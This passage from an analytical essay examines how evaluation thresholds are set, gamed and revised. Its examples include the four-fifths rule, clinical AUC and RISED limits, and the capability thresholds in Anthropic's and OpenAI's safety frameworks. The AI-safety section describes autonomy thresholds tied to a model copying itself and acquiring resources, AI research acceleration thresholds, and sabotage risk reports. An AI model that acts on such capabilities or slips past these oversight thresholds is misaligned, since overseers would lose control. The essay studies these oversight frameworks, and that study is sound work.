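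White and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hussey and colleagues, *An aberrant abundance of Cronbach's alpha values at .70*, which found the same problem with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a questionnaire's consistency. An unusual number of values were at 0.70, Nunnally's minimum for early research.

White and colleagues warn that inflated AUCs could lead to missed diseases and unnecessary treatment, but they did not study any model in clinical practice. They also think inflation explains some of the drop in performance when researchers test a published model on new patients. Such drops have other causes too. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had an AUC of only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries outside the setting where it was developed. Refitting it to local data raised the AUC to 0.75, so differences between the settings probably explain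 much of the drop.

RISED is too new for anyone to look for clustering around its limits, but a developer could meet some of them without improving the model. The 5% limit on flipped decisions applies to the average over several ways of altering patients' records, and the user chooses the alterations. If four alterations flip 12%, 6%, 4% and 2% of decisions, the average is 6%. Adding four alterations that flip nothing lowers it to 3%. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of alterations and want reviewers to assess the result and the alterations together.

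Publishing a poor result can also lead to improvements. Bellibatlu and colleagues defend clear verdicts by citing a 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini, who found that companies corrected their AI products after researchers published measurements of bias. But the companies were responding to public criticism backed by numbers, so the study does not show that a pass/fail verdict would have had the same effect.

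### How the four-fifths rule spread

The best-documented case of a rule of thumb becoming a standard comes from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make a hiring practice unlawful if it disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in 1971, in a case about a power company whose education and test requirements were not significantly related to job performance.

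The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate for any group. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 38/50, or 0.76. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. In 1979 they explained that the rule was a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

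The guidelines also allow exceptions, because the ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. With 100 applicants of each sex, the difference between 50% and 38% is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. With 1,000 of each sex and hiring rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, but chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) explains that courts use a longer procedure. The person suing must show that a practice caused a disparity, usually with a significance test and a suitable comparison population. The employer can then argue that business needs justify the practice. A ratio of selection rates below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

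Computer scientists removed most of these conditions. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues defined "disparate impact" in a dataset as a ratio of 0.8 or less between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable outcome. Their definition applies to any yes/no decision, includes no significance test and does not allow for a justification. It also compares other groups with the majority group, whereas the guidelines compare them with the group that has the highest rate.

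The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose an employer selects 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from one minority and 45% from another. Neither minority is at a disadvantage compared with the majority. But the 1978 rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, here 60%, and both of the other groups fall below four-fifths of that rate (48%).

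The result also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If a bank approves 98% of one group's loan applications and 92% of another's, the ratio is 0.94 and the bank passes. But its rejection rates are 2% and 8%, so it turns down the second group four times as often.

Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and extended it to decisions outside employment. Another, AI Fairness 360, included an equivalent limit in a tutorial on medical spending. Bellibatlu and colleagues cited AI Fairness 360 for RISED's limit on AUC gaps. If they meant the 80% default, it doesn't support their limit, because a ratio of selection rates and a difference in AUC measure different things.

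Microsoft's Fairlearn was the only one of the seven without a suggested threshold, and Watkins and colleagues praise its developers for their care. But the researchers also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% from AI Fairness 360. Leaving out a default may therefore just send some users elsewhere for one.

The toolkits were downloaded at least 600,000 times in total, but that figure doesn't show how many people used the threshold or made worse decisions because of it. Watkins and colleagues warn that users could draw false conclusions about whether they are complying with the law, but report no case in which this led to a penalty.

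The strongest argument for the four-fifths rule is that it helps people decide where to investigate using only a few counts and a division. Watkins and colleagues note that regulators with limited resources use it outside court. Lawyers also recommend regular checks to employers, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers who analyse their hiring results can investigate problems before anyone sues. This is a good reason to monitor selection rates, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.80 over another number.

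Even for screening, an agency that used only the ratio would miss the employer with 1,000 applicants of each sex and a ratio of 0.84. Adding a significance test would take little extra work because it uses the same counts.

### The rule's legal standing in 2026

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official source, the 1978 guidelines. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, although "still in effect today". They object especially to the studies employers must do to justify a practice, which can require up to 34 "essential" items of documentation. They don't mention the four-fifths rule.

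One argument against liability for unequal results is that it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, for example, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. This resembles the problem with AUC targets, since an employer can improve its ratio of promotion rates between racial groups by changing who gets promoted, without making the exam fairer.

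The same case shows that the ratio is not the legal test. Black and Hispanic candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates, far below four-fifths. In 2009, the Supreme Court nevertheless held that the city lacked a strong basis for believing it would be liable if it used the results, so discarding them was unlawful discrimination.

The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. Before any final rule had appeared, National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC said its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

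Rescission would not abolish disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into law in 1991. Daily Report points out that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't change that law, and that states such as California and New Jersey have passed or proposed their own requirements for AI in hiring. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders dispute the opinion and criticise its heavy reliance on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep analysing their results.

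If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, toolkits that include the 80% threshold will keep it until someone edits the code. Users who rely on documentation that calls it a legal requirement might not notice that the guidelines have been withdrawn.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Clinical thresholds also change. In 2013, two American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for recommending statins, which reduce cholesterol, to people without cardiovascular disease. The new threshold was a 7.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force set the threshold for its main recommendation at 10%. A patient with an 8% risk could therefore get different advice depending on which guideline the doctor followed. Wynants and colleagues (2019) cited detailed analyses of harms and benefits indicating that the threshold was still too low.

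Changing a model's operating threshold can reverse the verdict on the model. Suppose a hospital requires the ovarian tumour model ADNEX to have a specificity of at least 0.65. With an operating threshold of 6%, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is 0.59 to 0.64, so the model fails. With 10%, the interval is 0.67 to 0.72, so it passes. If a new guideline changes the operating threshold, the hospital therefore needs to reconsider its acceptance threshold too, even if it keeps the same model and has the same kinds of patients.

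Evidence about a product can become outdated when the developer changes it. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2021 test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, in which its AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Epic then revised the model, and the second version's AUC was at least 0.82 in all four health systems studied by Wong, Currey and colleagues. Other differences between the studies may explain some of the increase. But a hospital could no longer use the 0.63 to reject the current version. A minimum AUC of 0.70, which the first version failed to reach, would also not distinguish between the four sites, because the second version exceeded it at all of them.

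Progress in AI can make a threshold too easy within months. In December 2022, Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on medical exam questions, clearing a pass mark that most earlier models had missed. By May 2023, a successor, Med-PaLM 2, had reached 86.5%. Passing was briefly a sign that a model was unusually capable, but it now barely distinguishes one leading model from another.

Progress does not make every threshold wrong. If a hospital based its minimum on the consequences of errors, a system that did more good than harm last year will still do so this year under the same conditions. But a better system may now be available. Suppose one system's net benefit is equivalent to finding 70 cases per 1,000 patients, compared with 65 for the hospital's doctors. If a rival system equivalent to 80 cases comes on sale at a similar cost, the first still beats the doctors, but a hospital that has bought neither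 should prefer the second.

### One number in two settings

The same acceptance threshold can be too strict for one use and too lax for another. RISED sets a 5% limit on decisions that flip because of differences in recording. Suppose 6% of decisions flip in a tool that selects patients for flu vaccination reminders, and 4% flip in a tool that decides which patients with chest pain can go home. Suppose also that half of the flips lead to wrong decisions, and that a wrong decision causes serious harm once in 300 cases for the reminders and once in 10 for chest pain. The reminder tool would then fail the limit while causing serious harm in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and the chest pain tool would pass while causing it in 20 of every 10,000.

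| | Flu reminders | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that flip, per 1,000 patients | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions, per 1,000 patients | 30 | 20 |
| Serious harms, per 1,000 patients | 0.1 | 2 |
| Verdict with a 5% limit, given enough data | fail | pass |
| Flip rate that would cause 1 serious harm per 1,000 | 60% | 2% |

The reminder tool fails the 5% limit and the chest-pain tool passes, although flips in the chest-pain tool do 20 times as much harm. A hospital willing to accept one serious harm per 1,000 patients would need a limit of 2% for the chest-pain tool and almost no limit for the reminder tool.

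The range derived from the four-fifths rule can fail a model with a small difference between groups and pass one with a much larger difference, even when the stakes are the same. The toolkit Aequitas treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and its developers apply this range to other metrics, including false positive rates. A model that wrongly flags 1% of one group and 1.5% of another has a ratio of 1.5 and fails, although the difference is only 5 people per 1,000. A model with rates of 40% and 48% has a ratio of 1.2 and passes, although the difference is 80 people per 1,000.

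The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a real example of false assurance. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, it had passed internal benchmarks, but in the 2021 test it missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. A system can therefore pass its developer's checks and perform badly elsewhere. The cause was not necessarily an unsuitable threshold, because the model may have done much better on the patients used for the internal checks.

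False alarms are harder to document, because rejected systems produce no outcomes.

### How often do people keep the defaults?

No published study appears to have measured how often users of evaluation software change its default thresholds. Download counts don't show whether users changed the defaults, and the data scientist who borrowed a threshold from AI Fairness 360 is a single case. Research on pension plans has found that many employees keep the default savings rate, so many evaluators plausibly keep default thresholds too. But evaluators may have more expertise than those employees, and some have to explain their choices to a regulator or a hospital committee.

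Researchers could get a first estimate from published evaluations by recording which toolkit each team used, whether the team kept the default threshold and what reason it gave. They would miss private evaluations at companies and hospitals, where people may be less likely to explain their choices. Toolkit developers could also ask users for permission to collect their settings.

The software could discourage users from accepting defaults without thinking. RISED's package already displays a warning when users measure patients' need with the same outcome that the model was trained to predict. It could display a similar warning when users keep the default limits, and developers could test whether users then choose limits for their own use or just dismiss the warning.

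## How can thresholds be revised without being bent to suit the result?

A default that nobody recalibrates can stay wrong for years, but people who can recalibrate it whenever they like can also loosen it after seeing the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues let users change every limit in RISED. Their model for simulated patients fails at the default limit of 5% flipped decisions but passes at 7.5%. A hospital that wanted the model could set the limit to 7.5%, call this recalibration and report a pass.

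The hospital might be right, because some uses tolerate more flips. But someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell an honest adjustment from one made to get a pass, or compare this pass with a failure at a hospital that kept the 5% threshold. One sign that an adjustment was made to get a pass is that nobody would have raised the reason for it if the system had already passed.

### How much a free choice helps

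Suppose a system finds 77% of the patients who have a disease, and the minimum to pass is 80%. If the developer tests it on 200 such patients, it must find at least 160, and it will do so by luck about 18% of the time. The table shows how that chance grows if the developer can make some choices after seeing the results.

| What the developer can choose afterwards | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
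| One of two metrics | 33% |
| One of three age groups | 45% |
| Metric and age group | 70% |
| A minimum of 80%, 78% or 75% | 78% |
| Age group and minimum | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the second metric also gives an 18% chance, that each age group has 200 patients with the disease, and that the results are independent. With three age groups, for example, the chance is 1 − 0.82³, or 45%. Related metrics or overlapping groups would help the developer less.

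A developer who can choose among minimums of 80%, 78% and 75% in effect has a minimum of 75%, because any score of 75% or more can pass. The developer need not be dishonest, since each number could come from a respectable paper.

A developer who can lower the minimum after seeing the result has a better chance of passing, even if the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above the minimum. That requirement cuts the chance of passing with an 80% minimum from 18% to under 1%, but the chance rises to about 14% if the developer can switch to a 75% minimum afterwards.

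### Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. The companies write these thresholds themselves and can change them. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, so companies have an incentive to raise it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, 11 other companies have followed, and laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

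The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a threshold for autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks that could lead to a model copying itself and acquiring resources. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* and its discussion quote the test as a success rate above 50% on such tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the threshold would have triggered the company's third level of safeguards. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that leads to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but doesn't trigger them automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and by then believed that these capabilities did not require the stricter safeguards.

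Critics objected to how Anthropic treated the threshold before it changed the policy. Some readers took the original policy to mean that 50% on a suite of five tasks was the threshold itself, but an Anthropic evaluation report had described 50% as a "yellow line", which suggests a warning. If those readers were right, the company had already softened the threshold in practice. The policy's original wording was confusing enough to allow either reading.

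In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed some lapses under the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The new version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Still, relaxing a deadline after missing it needs a reason independent of the miss.

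OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new version, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold can be deployed once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The old risk rating also took safeguards into account, so the two rules are more alike than they sound, but the new one relies on a judgement of what is sufficient. Fortune reported that the new version also allowed for the release of a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

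The same revision dropped persuasion as a category. In the first version, a model was at the critical level if its content had "persuasive effectiveness strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that society's need to respond to persuasive AI did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Other experts praised the company for publishing an update that no law required.

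The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the new thresholds for cyberattacks, calling High vague and Critical "extremely high". Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The Critical threshold was therefore not too high to matter. OpenAI announced this a day after reaching its conclusion, and it treated an inconclusive result as a reason to act.

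The most complicated case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025, the company set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another at dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The wording then changed twice more:

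| Date in 2026 | What would count as dramatic acceleration | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | AI compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | part of a complete rewrite |
| 2 April | the same, but meaning progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | readers found the wording ambiguous |
| 8 July | progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI | a constant pace might not lead to further acceleration |

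A numerical example shows the effect of the July change. In the policy's own example, normal progress is a ninefold gain each year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Suppose that other sources of progress slow, so that the yearly gain would be only threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 is 9, but the overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold is not met.

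Anthropic's argument for this change is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the change makes the threshold harder to reach. The April clarification did too, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The July version also says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, which would describe the old entry-level threshold.

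The revisions did not prevent an unwelcome finding. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a prospectus filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

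A company can also keep a threshold but change what it must do when a model crosses it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

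*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* described this as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the rewrite, replied to such complaints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. That is a fair defence of the change, but it also means outsiders should have put less trust in the earlier commitments.

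Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether test results prompted any of the changes. The February rewrite came suspiciously soon after Anthropic had trouble ruling out the entry-level threshold, but the company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, whether or not they crossed that threshold. Some revisions also added rules rather than relaxing them. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and a further one for weapons development in March 2025.

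### Controls on changing a threshold

Ali and colleagues want the business owner, the model's owner and the bank's risk function to agree on the limits before anyone sees the results. In their pilot, writing everything down in advance helped the bank find the two limits in the wrong order and a design in which the model graded itself.

Evidence from psychology suggests that preregistration reduces selective reporting. Schäfer and Schwarz found that the median correlation in preregistered studies was less than half that in other studies, though the two sets may also have covered different questions.

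Registration is harder when tests quickly become outdated. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed often. A developer could deal with this by registering the threshold and the original tests, along with a rule that it may add tests but must report the results of any it drops.

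**Evaluators can agree in advance on how a threshold may change.** Medical device makers can do something similar for software updates. A significant change to a device's software normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, their benefits and risks, and the criteria an updated device has to meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

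Such a plan keeps the criteria fixed while the product changes. To revise the criteria themselves, an evaluator can fix the formula and let only certain inputs change. In the earlier example with a specificity of 80%, where one found case was worth 19 false alarms, the minimum sensitivity was 62% when 10% of people had the condition. If that share falls to 8%, the same formula gives

1 − 0.80 × (1/19) × (0.92/0.08) = 0.52.

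The minimum falls to 52%, and nobody has to decide whether to be lenient. If prevalence rises to 12%, the minimum rises to 69%. People could still argue about the new prevalence estimate, so the plan should also specify which data to use and how often to update them.

Wu and colleagues build limits of this kind into ClinGuard. Hospitals can adjust numerical cut-offs only within declared ranges, and the software rejects settings outside them. Some rules are fixed for every hospital, such as the rule that unresolved uncertainty can't lead to approval. A log records each decision with the version of the policy in force at the time, and later edits to the log leave a trace. The log alone can't stop someone with high-level access from deleting or replacing records. These restrictions haven't yet been tested in live care.

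**The people who set a threshold should be separate from those whose models must meet it.** At OpenAI, a group of company leaders advises on safeguards and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Both companies therefore control the thresholds for releases they benefit from.

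Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust has to approve their selection. METR's review suggests that this independence can make a difference, since METR was willing to say that the models might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether any conclusions depended on the missing material. However, METR applied a threshold that Anthropic had written and had revised only four months earlier.

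**Reporting the result under both the old and new thresholds** is the easiest control. In the opening example, the hospital would report that the model failed at 5% and passed at 7.5%, and explain why it preferred 7.5%. It should also apply the new limit to systems it has already rejected, because some of them might now pass.

Developers can start by publishing the old wording. Anthropic posts marked-up copies of most revisions to its policy, though not of the February 2026 rewrite, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on the changes to two of its thresholds. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* goes further and keeps the original text, target date and outcome of each former goal. One goal, to match outside participants at finding ways around the company's safeguards, had a target date of 1 January 2027, and the archive lists it as completed on 6 October 2026. A similar archive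 for thresholds could include the verdict on each model under each version.

If a long-standing threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, had an expiry date, its owner would have to defend it again when that date came. Setting the date before testing also makes it harder to time a change to rescue a particular system.

The old threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Otherwise, the owner could escape it by missing the review. Some reviews should depend on events instead of dates. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. Ali and colleagues require a new evaluation after any change to the model, its instructions or the human checks around it.

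There is little direct evidence that plans for change, separate owners or expiry dates lead to better verdicts on AI systems. Reporting the results under both the old and new thresholds needs the least evidence to justify it, because it adds only a line of text and lets readers judge the change for themselves.

### Three ways to present a default

RISED, EnterpriseVal and a method for measuring how employees use AI all treat thresholds as open to revision, but in different ways. In RISED, Bellibatlu and colleagues give users a table of default thresholds with a source for each. The table is easy to use, and hospitals that keep the defaults can compare verdicts. However, it gives no guidance on how far a hospital could reasonably move a threshold or what evidence it would need.

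Young (2026) is more cautious in *Adoption Telemetry*, which uses software logs to work out whether a company's employees have changed how they work with an AI tool or only try it now and then. Recurring use means activity in at least three different weeks. Deeper use requires at least six active weeks, a success rate of 55% or more, and at least 12 turns of conversation in 60% of sessions. Young calls each of these thresholds a "proposed default" and keeps them in one public configuration file so that others can dispute them.

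Young tested the method on six simulated workforces of 167 people, one healthy and five with a typical problem, such as a few enthusiasts doing most of the work. The software diagnosed all six correctly. But Young developed the thresholds and the simulated workforces together, and acknowledges that the test is therefore circular. The test shows that the software can separate the problems it was designed to separate, but provides little evidence about real companies.

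One of Young's choices also shows how expected results can shape a threshold. Published data suggest that only about 2% of AI users reach deep use. Young therefore set the threshold for a "healthy" rate of progress to the deeper stages above 100%, which no workforce can reach, and reserved "failing" for rates below 1%. This avoids labelling almost every company a failure, but it gives a company where 1.5% of people progress the same "at risk" rating as one where 60% do. Young explains the choice openly, so a reader can reject it. Young hopes eventually to replace the fixed thresholds with comparisons between companies, which would show which companies are ahead but not how much use is enough.

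In EnterpriseVal, Ali and colleagues have each firm set its own limits, based on the harm an error would cause and the checks already in place. This suits a decision about one workflow but makes firms hard to compare. The EnterpriseVal index measures how far a score is above the outer limit, as a share of the distance between the outer and inner limits. In the pilot, the limits for finding relevant policy requirements were 75% (outer) and 80% (inner), so a score of 80% counts as 1. At a bank with limits of 70% and 90%, the same score would count as 0.5.

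The weights given to each metric can also affect which model comes first. With equal weights, Llama 4 scored 2.59 on the overall index and Gemini 2.5 scored 2.45. Ali and colleagues report that giving more weight to unsupported statements and citations reversed the order, with 2.37 for Llama and 2.62 for Gemini. But the weights they list for the six metrics add up to 1.15, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 2.40 for Llama and 2.39 for Gemini, which is practically a tie. Either way, a team that chose the weights after seeing the scores could influence the ranking. Ali and colleagues want firms to fix the weights in advance.

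| | Bellibatlu and colleagues | Young | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the number | default with a cited source | proposed default, not yet validated | the firm's own limit |
| Who can change it | any user | any user | three parties, before seeing results |
| Can users compare verdicts? | if they keep the defaults | if they keep the defaults | no |

Ali and colleagues suggest asking similar firms to set limits independently for the same made-up task. If the limits were close, the industry could adopt a common reference. Until someone tries this, evaluators can keep their results largely comparable by publishing the score with its confidence interval, and the verdicts under both a common default threshold and their own. Readers who disagree with both thresholds can then apply a different one.

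### A record to publish with a threshold

A short record lets others check a threshold and notice when it changes. The example below uses the invented tool that decides which patients with chest pain can go home.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | At most 2% of decisions may flip when staff record the same facts differently. |
| Source | The hospital's own calculation, replacing RISED's default of 5%. |
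| What the source shows | At 2%, flips cause about 1 serious harm per 1,000 patients, the most the hospital will accept. |
| Intended use | Deciding which patients with chest pain can leave this emergency department. |
| Evidence | In a review of past cases, half of the flips led to wrong decisions, and 1 wrong decision in 10 caused serious harm. |
| Sensitivity of the verdict | The tool flips 4% of decisions, so it fails at 2% and would pass at 5%. It would be acceptable if no more than 1 wrong decision in 20 caused serious harm. |
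| Owner | The patient safety committee, which excludes the vendor and the team that chose the tool. |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or sooner if the model or the record system changes. The 2% limit applies until the committee replaces it. |

Critics can use the entry on sensitivity to see which estimate to challenge. If new data showed that only 1 wrong decision in 30 caused serious harm, the hospital would have a good reason to raise the limit to 6%. The tool would then pass if its confidence interval lay below 6%.

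A team that borrows a threshold can complete the record in a few minutes. It might enter "other evaluators use this number" for what the source shows and "none yet" for evidence.
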